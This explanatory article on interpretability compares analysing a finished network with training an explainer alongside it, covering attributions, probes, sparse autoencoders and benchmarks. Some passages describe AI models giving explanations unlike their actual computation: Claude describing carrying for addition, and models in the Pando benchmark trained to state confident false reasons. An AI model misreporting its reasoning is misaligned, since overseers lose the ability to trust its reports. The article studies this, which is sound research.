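# Explaining a finished neural network versus training an explainer together with it

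## What separates explaining a finished model from training an explainer with it?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Explaining one means giving a person an understandable account of why it produced some output, or of how it produces outputs in general. Researchers can analyse a trained network without changing it, which yields a post-hoc explanation. They can also train the network and its means of explanation together, which yields a co-trained explanation and also changes the network. In both cases, the predictor is the model whose outputs need explaining, and the explainer is whatever produces the explanation. The explainer may be an algorithm, a second network or a part of the predictor itself.

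### Networks, losses and the wish for reasons

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by an adjustable number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The units' outputs are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training sets a network's weights. The designer picks a loss, a formula that turns the gap between the network's output and the desired output into a single number, where lower is better. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how a slight change would affect the loss. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. A loss that scores only outputs does not favor computations that people can follow. But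 designers can add other terms to the loss, including a measure of how well an explanation fits, and co-training depends on being able to do this.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, points out that developers specify how models learn, not what they learn. Two models can give identical outputs on a test but compute them differently, one from features that still work when conditions change and the other from a shortcut that fails.

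The practical stakes are easiest to see in hiring. If a model recommends against an applicant, and an explanation shows that the word "Woman", in a line about a women's chess club, weighed heavily, that is a reason to distrust the model. Fairness metrics can catch this sort of problem, but Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that they only measure attributes somebody thought to measure. The paper cites investigators who found hiring criteria that such metrics wouldn't normally cover. A hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience for a job entering patient data, and a clerk position turned away applicants who didn't mention floor-buffing.

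### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model whose explanation of its answer differs from the computation that produced it. The company's researchers traced what happens inside its model Claude when it adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total roughly and one that works out the last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain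 arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The account of the two paths is itself a post-hoc explanation, and the researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts.

This failure also occurs outside arithmetic. Training a text generator on human-written explanations trains it for plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, and does not guarantee faithfulness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) raised the same concern about language models' reports on their own condition, such as "I'm uncertain". Changing the framing shifted these reports even though the functional state stayed fixed.

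The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how the reader uses it. A biologist who uses an explanation to choose which stretches of a genome to test wastes an experiment if the explanation is wrong. A judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning can't test it with an experiment, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

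Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right or helps them. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet no highlight would reflect anything the model computed. Where the explainer can make its own predictions, researchers often measure fidelity instead, meaning how often the explainer and predictor give the same output. Fidelity doesn't depend on human judgment, but two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons.

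Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, than look for a counterexample to disprove each method.

### Which weights does the explanation loss update?

The two approaches differ in which weights they adjust to improve the explanation. The predictor has weights θ, and the explainer has weights φ. $L_{task}$ is the ordinary loss on predictions, and $L_{exp}$, the explanation loss, measures how badly the explainer accounts for the predictor.

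For a post-hoc explanation, training the predictor comes first and ends with fixed weights θ̂. The explainer then adapts to them:

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{exp}(\hat\theta, \phi)$$

For a co-trained explanation, both sets of weights adapt at once:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; L_{task}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{exp}(\theta, \phi)$$

The number λ sets how much prediction error the designer will accept for a better explanation score. At λ = 0, the explanation score has no effect on how the predictor trains.

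*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) states both problems. Its system, FLINT, classifies images. The explainer reads activations from chosen layers of the predictor, condenses them into a few dozen "attributes" and predicts the class from a weighted combination of those. The explanation loss penalises the explainer for disagreeing with the predictor, for attributes from which a decoder cannot reconstruct the image, and for using many attributes on one image or the same few on all of them. Each penalty has its own coefficient, in place of a single λ. Applying all the penalties from the start made training go badly, so FLINT adds them one at a time over the first few passes through the data. The post-hoc version freezes the predictor and drops the task loss but keeps the same explainer design.

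*A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) makes the same switch for models that flag faulty software. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher whose weights stay fixed. Here the student is the explainer, and the imitation loss also updates the teacher.

A toy case shows what unfreezing the predictor does. Take two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, coded as +1 or −1, independent and equally likely to be either. Let the correct output be $x_1 + 0.5\,x_1x_2$, so that the first input decides the sign and the second decides how strongly it counts. The predictor has the form $a x_1 + b x_1x_2$ and can learn this exactly. The explainer may only use a plain weighted sum, $c x_1 + d x_2$, because a person can read that at a glance. With mean squared error for both losses,

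$$L_{task} = (a-1)^2 + (b-0.5)^2, \qquad L_{exp} = (a-c)^2 + b^2 + d^2.$$

In the post hoc case, the predictor is already fixed at a = 1 and b = 0.5. The best explainer has c = 1 and d = 0, and its error is 0.25 because a weighted sum cannot express the interaction between the inputs. Co-training leaves a, c and d the same but changes b to 0.5/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, the explanation error falls to 0.0625 and the task error rises from zero to 0.0625.

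The explanation is the same in both cases, that $x_1$ counts and $x_2$ does not. It became more accurate because the predictor changed to match it. So a falling explanation loss can mean that the explainer got better at describing the predictor, or that the predictor became easier to describe. Large networks can usually reach about the same accuracy in many ways, so they may lose much less accuracy than the toy predictor did, but experiments are needed to show this.

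A post-hoc explanation describes the model people actually use. But as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, training for prediction alone creates no explanatory variables tied to the prediction, so nothing guarantees that the explanation is right. Co-training can tie such variables to the prediction, but it produces a different model. It also rewards the predictor and explainer for lowering $L_{exp}$ together in any way, even one that teaches a reader nothing.

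### Four arrangements

In practice there are more than two set-ups, because some explainers have no weights to train and others sit inside the predictor.

| Arrangement | Familiar example | Weights that move for the sake of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed algorithm applied to a fixed model | Saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output | None |
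| A trained explainer on a fixed model | Sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary | The explainer's only |
| Predictor and explainer trained together | A selector that picks which words of a text the predictor may see | Both |
| A predictor whose architecture contains the explanation | Concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named variables through which the prediction must pass | The predictor's own, since the explainer is part of it |

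The question about weights has a slightly less clear answer for explanations built into the architecture. Designers of a concept bottleneck can train the whole model jointly, or first train the part that recognises the concepts and then the part that predicts from them. In the second case, the loss on the concepts affects only the weights of the first part. A small decision tree has no explanation loss, and its designer makes it readable by restricting its form before training.

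### The quarrel over "post-hoc", "ante-hoc" and "intrinsic"

Most authors use "post-hoc" to mean roughly the analysis of a model that already exists, but they agree less about the opposite term. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, find "ante-hoc" applied to transparent models, to models that output an explanation along with a prediction, and to models that are themselves the explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, counts concept bottlenecks as ante-hoc but reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that need no deliberate intervention in their design. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, prefer "intrinsic" for anything that concerns a model's design. They also use "interpretability"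 for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to scientific knowledge, while Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably.

Some of this difference is only labelling, and the usual terms conflate how an explanation was trained with where it sits in the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic methods by position: their interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets this definition. FLINT's explainer doesn't, even when trained together with the predictor, because it branches off from the predictor, and changing one of its attributes leaves the predictor's answer the same. Parekh and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness for this reason, and add that anyone who puts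 faithfulness first could let the explainer make the final decision. That would make FLINT intrinsic by Gao and colleagues' definition without changing any of its weights.

Sokol and Vogt argue that even a transparent model may need post-hoc explanation. Anyone can follow the branches of a decision tree, but a tree with thousands of branches explains nothing until someone extracts the few rules that matter for the case at hand. This extraction happens after training and does not change the model, so it is post-hoc in the ordinary sense, yet it can be entirely truthful because the rules come straight from the model. Sokol and Vogt suggest asking whether an explanation's information comes from the model itself or from a separate stand-in for it. Transparent models can also be misread. They cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to assume that the feature at its root was the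 most important, which is not always true.

Madsen and colleagues describe two rival paradigms. Followers of the intrinsic paradigm hold that only models designed to be explainable can be explained. Followers of the post-hoc paradigm hold that black-box models can be explained too, though perhaps with difficulty, and that such models will apply more widely. Madsen and colleagues think neither paradigm has achieved much. Intrinsic designs often constrain only part of a network. For example, a modular network may answer a question by chaining components with readable names like "find" and "filter", but each component is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. Post-hoc researchers have no control over the model, and they have repeatedly proposed methods and then debunked them. This summary is harsh, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that claims that a model is "inherently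 interpretable" need to be verified like any others.

Madsen and colleagues offer three candidates for a new paradigm, all of which train an ordinary black-box model with explanation in mind. One optimises the predictor so that a given explanation method becomes faithful, which is co-training as defined above. Another trains the predictor so that faithfulness becomes easy to measure. A common test of faithfulness deletes the supposedly important words and checks whether the prediction changes, but a network that was never trained on texts with missing words may react to the gaps themselves. Training on such texts removes this problem, and a search can then look for the explanation that scores best on the test. This approach does not fit neatly into any of the four arrangements, because it trains the predictor for the sake of explanation but does not train an explainer.

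Madsen and colleagues' remaining candidate is a model that explains itself, as chatbots do when asked for their reasons. In principle, such a model has access to everything that produced its answer. But it learned what explanations look like from people, who couldn't see how it works, and the researchers knew of no way to make its explanations faithful.

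## Why can explanations of a finished model mislead?

A post-hoc method produces a result, such as a score for each word of a text, and a person infers from it how the predictor works. The method usually computes the result correctly. Mistakes arise in the inference, and they differ between feature attributions, classifiers trained on activations and sparse autoencoders.

### Feature attribution: tiny changes and missing inputs

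A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered for an output. The scores that take the least compute come from gradients. A researcher runs the predictor on the input, picks one output number, such as the score for "reject", and uses backpropagation to calculate how steeply that number would rise or fall if each input number changed slightly. These slopes are exact, but they describe only tiny changes, and a reader usually wants to know what would happen if a word were removed.

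The obvious alternative is to take the part away and measure the difference. For a predictor f, an input x and a part i, the score is

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i).$$

A toy predictor shows how both scores can go wrong. Let $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where an output of 1 means "reject" and the inputs measure how damaging two remarks in an application are. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is 1. The slope for the first remark is zero, because 1.99 or 2.01 would also give 1, so the gradient gives no weight to the remark that caused the rejection. Removing that remark lowers the output to 0. If instead both inputs equal 1, the slopes are still zero, and removing either remark alone changes nothing, because the other is enough for a rejection. Both methods then give both remarks a score of zero, although removing the two together would reverse the decision.

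Comparing the scores of two post-hoc methods can reveal a wrong explanation, as defenders of post-hoc work often say, but only when the scores disagree. Both methods can also give the same wrong explanation, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Removing a word is also a problem in real networks because they need a number in every input slot. The word has to be replaced with something else, such as zeros, a random word or a blank symbol, and the score may then partly reflect the effect of the replacement. Madsen and colleagues want to solve this problem by training on incomplete texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises a similar problem with gradients. They approximate the effect of removal only where the predictor is close to linear over the change the reader cares about, and ordinary training doesn't reward that linearity.

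However, training on incomplete texts produces a new predictor. Examining a retrained model doesn't show why the model already in use turned down an applicant, because the two may reach their decisions differently. The main advantage of post-hoc methods is that they leave the deployed model unchanged, which is true even when the methods are poor.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, recounts the main earlier findings that cast doubt on attribution methods. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. If a map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, it can't show what the network learned. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues altered inputs in ways that changed the maps but not the predictions. Later researchers adopted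 the random network as a control, and much of the evidence on probes and sparse autoencoders comes from it.

### Probes: information present and information used

A probe is a small classifier trained on a predictor's activations. For example, to test whether a language model represents sentiment, a researcher runs the model on sentences labelled positive or negative, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier, usually linear, to predict the labels from those activations. If it does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about sentiment that a linear classifier can extract.

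A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. For example, suppose a network copies two inputs into its hidden layer but outputs only the first. A probe for the second input would be right every time, even though that input has no effect on the output. Real networks also carry plenty of information that they may never use, because a word's identity tends to survive many layers of processing.

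A probe's success also doesn't show that the network learned to extract the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises work from 2018 and 2019 in which researchers recovered linguistic properties with high accuracy from untrained representations. The paper also tests this on BERT, an early language model. It randomises all the model's weights, feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews and trains probes to predict their sentiment. The probes reach non-trivial accuracy, probably because random weights scramble the words without erasing them, so a classifier can still learn to recognise the scrambled version of "awful".

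The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to emotion. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. A statistical correction removes that error and the analogous error with BERT, but it does not remove an effect that is well above chance and yet no larger than the same effect in a random network. For such effects, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised networks and reporting only the amount by which the original result exceeds theirs. In its own test of this method on probes, some findings disappear and many others shrink.

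An intervention can test whether the model uses the information. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, the researcher erases a property from the activations and checks whether the output changes. In the network with the two copied inputs, erasing the second doesn't change the output, so the researcher avoids wrongly concluding that the network uses it. This answers the objection without retraining the model. But the activations left after erasure may be unlike any that the later layers have processed, which is the missing-word problem again, in the activations instead of the input. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, such controls reduce false discoveries but don't close the gap between showing that information is present and showing that the model uses it. That seems right for a probe on its own, but too pessimistic for a probe followed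 by a careful intervention.

### Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary without a list

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require a list of properties in advance. They are based on the hypothesis that a network has more features to represent than a layer has units, so it gives each feature a direction in activation space and uses only a few features at a time. If so, it should be possible to recover the directions from activations alone.

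The researcher records the activations h at one layer of a frozen predictor over millions of words. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds h from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

The function σ sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of z says how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

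$$\mathbb{E}\left[\;\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. A language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and its success rate is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

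The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favors a short and accurate description of the predictor's activations. It doesn't measure how the predictor later uses those activations. Treating the SAE's features as the predictor's own units of computation is therefore an extra assumption. A first test is to train the SAE twice and compare the features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least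 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

At least some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The older SAEs with the penalty on z overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break down activations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

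*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply so far. They trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature has a similar counterpart in another run. The average was about 0.75, with most features recurring nearly always and a smaller group almost never. Their smaller dictionary may explain part of the difference from the earlier figures, but their looser matching rule probably does not, since strict one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches. Removing unstable features barely hurt the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for these features being active less often. The unstable features mostly tracked surface details such as substrings and punctuation.

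They also found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same region of activation space, just as two different pairs of arrows can span the same plane even if none of the arrows match. I think SAEs keep much of their value, because the features that matter most usually recur across runs. But these findings don't justify treating a single feature from one SAE as a part of the model, at least until somebody has checked that it recurs.

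### Scores that random networks also earn

If a feature recurs, it isn't an accident of the starting weights, but it may still not reflect anything the predictor learned. Researchers again used random networks to check whether it does.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the ordinary trained models, versions with the weights from before training, and versions with weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these replacements included the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and others did not. As a negative control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word. A language model then described and scored 100 features sampled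 from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, where typical features responded to a single word such as "trainers" or "papers". Such features get good auto-interpretability scores because the score measures how easy a feature is to describe, and a network can contain easily described features without having learned anything. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may still capture learned computation, but that the average score can't show this.

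In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the predictor and randomised the SAE instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check which directions the SAEs recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as one would expect in language, SAEs of four types captured 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three types recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. In an easier setting where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. The other three types recovered almost none, yet still captured about two-thirds of the variation. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the right features.

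The true features behind real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with baselines that were partly random. In some, they froze the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. In the main comparison, the baselines scored about the same as ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a single feature that tracks a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The causal editing test measures whether changing features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that its people speak French.

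These numbers are a little less damning than they look, because they rely on soft-frozen SAEs, which can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by up to 37 degrees, and training can freely set the direction of a perpendicular component 0.6 of its length. The fully frozen SAEs did worse on most tests. In one comparison they captured 58 to 60% of the variation, against 85% for the ordinary SAE, and they scored around 0.6 on causal editing. On tracking a concept with a single feature, however, an SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some feature will track almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs and not a verdict on SAEs, and the results support that reading.

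Benchmark scores may not show which of two SAEs is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite, by re-running its tests with new random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data. Two of the tests, which switch off features tied to one concept and look for selective damage to classifiers, failed badly. In some standard configurations, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from noise, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to whether the features are right. On several other metrics, a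 different variant scored best with each seed.

The most reliable test in the audit trains probes on a few SAE features at a time, using 113 datasets, up from five in the older version. It measures whether concepts are easy to read off from a few features, so a high score is again evidence that the information is present, but little evidence that the predictor uses it.

### What an intervention can confirm

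Researchers who use SAEs can answer most of this by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. This is a much better test than any description score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, sets out what it takes to do it well.

One detail matters right away. An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. If a researcher edits z and feeds the rebuilt activation back into the predictor, the output changes partly because of the edit and partly because of the reconstruction error. The fix is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

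$$h' = h + W_{dec}(z' - z).$$

Even a clean edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The survey describes a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that can be reproduced with two hidden units. Unit u tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, while unit v affects the output but is zero on all normal inputs. A researcher might suspect that the direction halfway between u and v carries the concept. To test this, they take one input where (u, v) = (0, 0) and another where it is (1, 0), and copy the second input's component along that direction into the first. The result is (0.5, 0.5). Now v is active, the output changes, and the hypothesis seems confirmed. But the output changed only because the edit activated v, which never happens on normal inputs.

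An edit that has no effect can also mislead. If a network has two routes to the same answer, switching off a feature on one of them may not change the output, even though the network was using that feature. So Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence about mechanism. For strong evidence, they want controls for reconstruction error, inputs that naturally differ in the property being studied, and tests of alternative routes. They also note that a feature can be useful for steering a model even when the explanation of its role is false.

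### Pando: do the tools beat asking?

All these tests check whether an explanation has the right properties. A more practical test is whether it helps somebody predict what the model will do. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, using models whose true rules are known.

Each of 720 finetuned copies of Gemma-2-2B made yes-or-no decisions in one of three settings (buying a car, choosing a film, violating a safety policy) from ten named fields, such as colour or horsepower. Each model followed a randomly drawn decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer. Another third learned to give a confident false reason, drawn from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned only to answer.

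Zhong and colleagues wanted this variation because of a flaw in many earlier tests. If a model will simply reveal its rule when asked, a tool that looks inside may seem helpful without adding anything. They put a bound on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples of the model's decisions, V its stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then the best achievable accuracy obeys

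$$0 \le Acc^*(D,V,W) - Acc^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)},$$

where I is mutual information, here the amount that the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what everything else already reveals. If the tool only repeats what the examples and the stated reason give away, the gain is zero.

In the test, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool on those inputs, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, averaged over the models in each group. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

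| Added to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient score for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens (reads middle layers as if they were the last) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
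| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking models for their reasons worked better than any tool when the reasons they gave were true. When models gave false reasons or none, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. Relevance patching had a larger advantage, about 10 points, when the agent had three examples instead of ten.

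Overall accuracy understates how much the gradient-based tools reveal, because the agent must also work out exact thresholds. On a separate score that checks only whether the agent named the right fields, relevance patching reached 78.4%, against 61.6% for examples alone. Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the tools' raw scores depended on which field was being scored or on whether that field was part of the rule. Being in the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients, and about 2% or less for the other tools. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation. These other tools show that the model represents the car's colour, but not whether the decision depends on it, and probes have the same problem.

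Gradients come out ahead here despite their faults. They measure a relation between input and output, whereas a list of active features describes a state. The decisions here also depend on only a handful of fields, so several inputs probably hide each other's effect less often than they would in long texts.

The result also supports post-hoc work in one respect. Agents that read false reasons mentioned the decoy fields more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%), while agents with relevance patching did not (5.7% against 5.1%). Relevance patching does not use a model's descriptions of itself, so training the models to give false ones did not mislead these agents.

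Still, the gains are small for a test this favourable to the tools. Each rule was a decision tree, and a program that searched for trees that fit the ten examples, without looking inside the models, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three groups. Knowing what kind of rule to expect helped nearly as much as the best tool did. Zhong and colleagues then had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better tool. After 78 experiments, it had gained one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error, and had found no new source of information.

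These results may not generalise far, because the models are small, the rules are artificial, and the low-rank finetuning that installed the rules may affect how readable they are. The SAEs came from a public collection for the original Gemma, so the test is weak evidence about SAEs trained on the finetuned models. A tool may also fail here because GPT-5.1 can't use its output, although the analysis of the raw scores suggests that most of the tools produced little useful information.

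### Is there one right explanation to find?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the usual standards of evidence single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of mechanism, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

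Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that fits the activations, and found 536 on average, or over 45,000 explanations in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms got perfect scores, in 159 different placements.

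The second result shows that interventions can confirm many post-hoc hypotheses about the same network. Here they confirmed 159, most of them incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one reading. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of readings but still left more than one.

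Having several surviving explanations may not matter if they all predict the same behaviour and allow the same control. A user could then pick any of them, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. I find it convincing for a user who stays within the tested cases, but less so for one who wants to know what the model will do elsewhere, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on a new one. A network with six hidden neurons may also tell us little about a language model. The researchers tried a larger network that reads handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That isn't proof for large models, but it is some reason to doubt that the problem goes away as networks grow.

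*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites this work against post-hoc explanation and proposes building the explanation into training instead. But the argument applies however the network got its weights. Once training ends, a co-trained predictor is a fixed network, and its circuits could be enumerated in the same way. The explainer may not be unique either. Suppose it condenses activations into attributes $a = Mh$ and predicts with a weighted sum $w^\top a$. For any invertible matrix $R$, the attributes $RMh$ with weights $R^{-\top}w$ give the same predictions and may mean something quite different. Sparsity penalties rule out many of these alternatives, and labels supplied by people rule out more, but the experiments with SAE seeds show that sparsity alone can leave more than one.

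Equally accurate models from different training runs can give contradictory attributions for the same input, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* stresses. Its remedy is to fix the list of concepts, the stand-in for a missing word and the rule for adding up contributions before training starts. Explanations from every run then use the same terms, but they can still differ, because two models may reach the same answer by weighting the concepts differently.

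Co-training can settle by construction how a network gets from certain variables to its output, which is the last step of its calculation. If the network calculates its output as a sum of contributions from named variables, that sum is how it performs this step, and no other reading of the step is equally valid. The XOR network's design doesn't settle the reading of any step between input and output. Co-training still leaves uncertain how the network computes the variables from the input and whether they mean what their names suggest. If the explainer only branches off from the predictor, as in FLINT, co-training doesn't settle even the last step.

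## Can an explainer be trained while the model stays fixed?

Researchers can give an explainer its own weights and train only those, leaving the predictor unchanged. Sparse autoencoders work this way, but someone still has to interpret the features they produce. More ambitious explainers, many of them full language models, answer questions about a fixed predictor or describe its activations in sentences. Training such an explainer can't make the predictor easier to describe, so a falling explanation loss means the explainer got better at whatever the loss measures. Choosing what to measure is difficult because nobody has a stock of correct explanations to train on. Designers instead use a substitute, such as the scores of older methods, the results of interventions, upcoming text or the activations themselves. An explainer can do well on any of these and still describe the predictor incorrectly.

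### Attributions in a single pass

Most feature attribution methods start from scratch on every input, and some run the predictor dozens of times. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a network that takes an input with n parts and immediately outputs n scores between 0 and 1.

The explainer has two losses. One rewards imitation. The researchers run existing attribution methods on each training input (14 of them for one image task), drop near-duplicates, drop any result that falls below a cut-off on any of ten faithfulness metrics, and train the explainer to match the rest. The other loss checks the explainer's scores φ(x) against the predictor f. The researchers remove various sets I of parts, measure the change Δ in the output, and reward a high correlation τ across those sets:

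$$\tau\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\phi(x)_i,\;\; \Delta\big(f(x),\, f(x\setminus I)\big)\Big].$$

Training starts with almost only the imitation loss and shifts towards the correlation loss. Both are needed. On retina scans, the explainer's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.36 with both losses, 0.46 with imitation only and 0.83 with correlation only.

Across twelve tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the best or joint best average rank on the ten metrics. On one image model, it took about 3 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 95 for integrated gradients and 121 for LIME, two popular methods. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, a successor the same team presented in 2026, reports beating all earlier methods on all the metrics.

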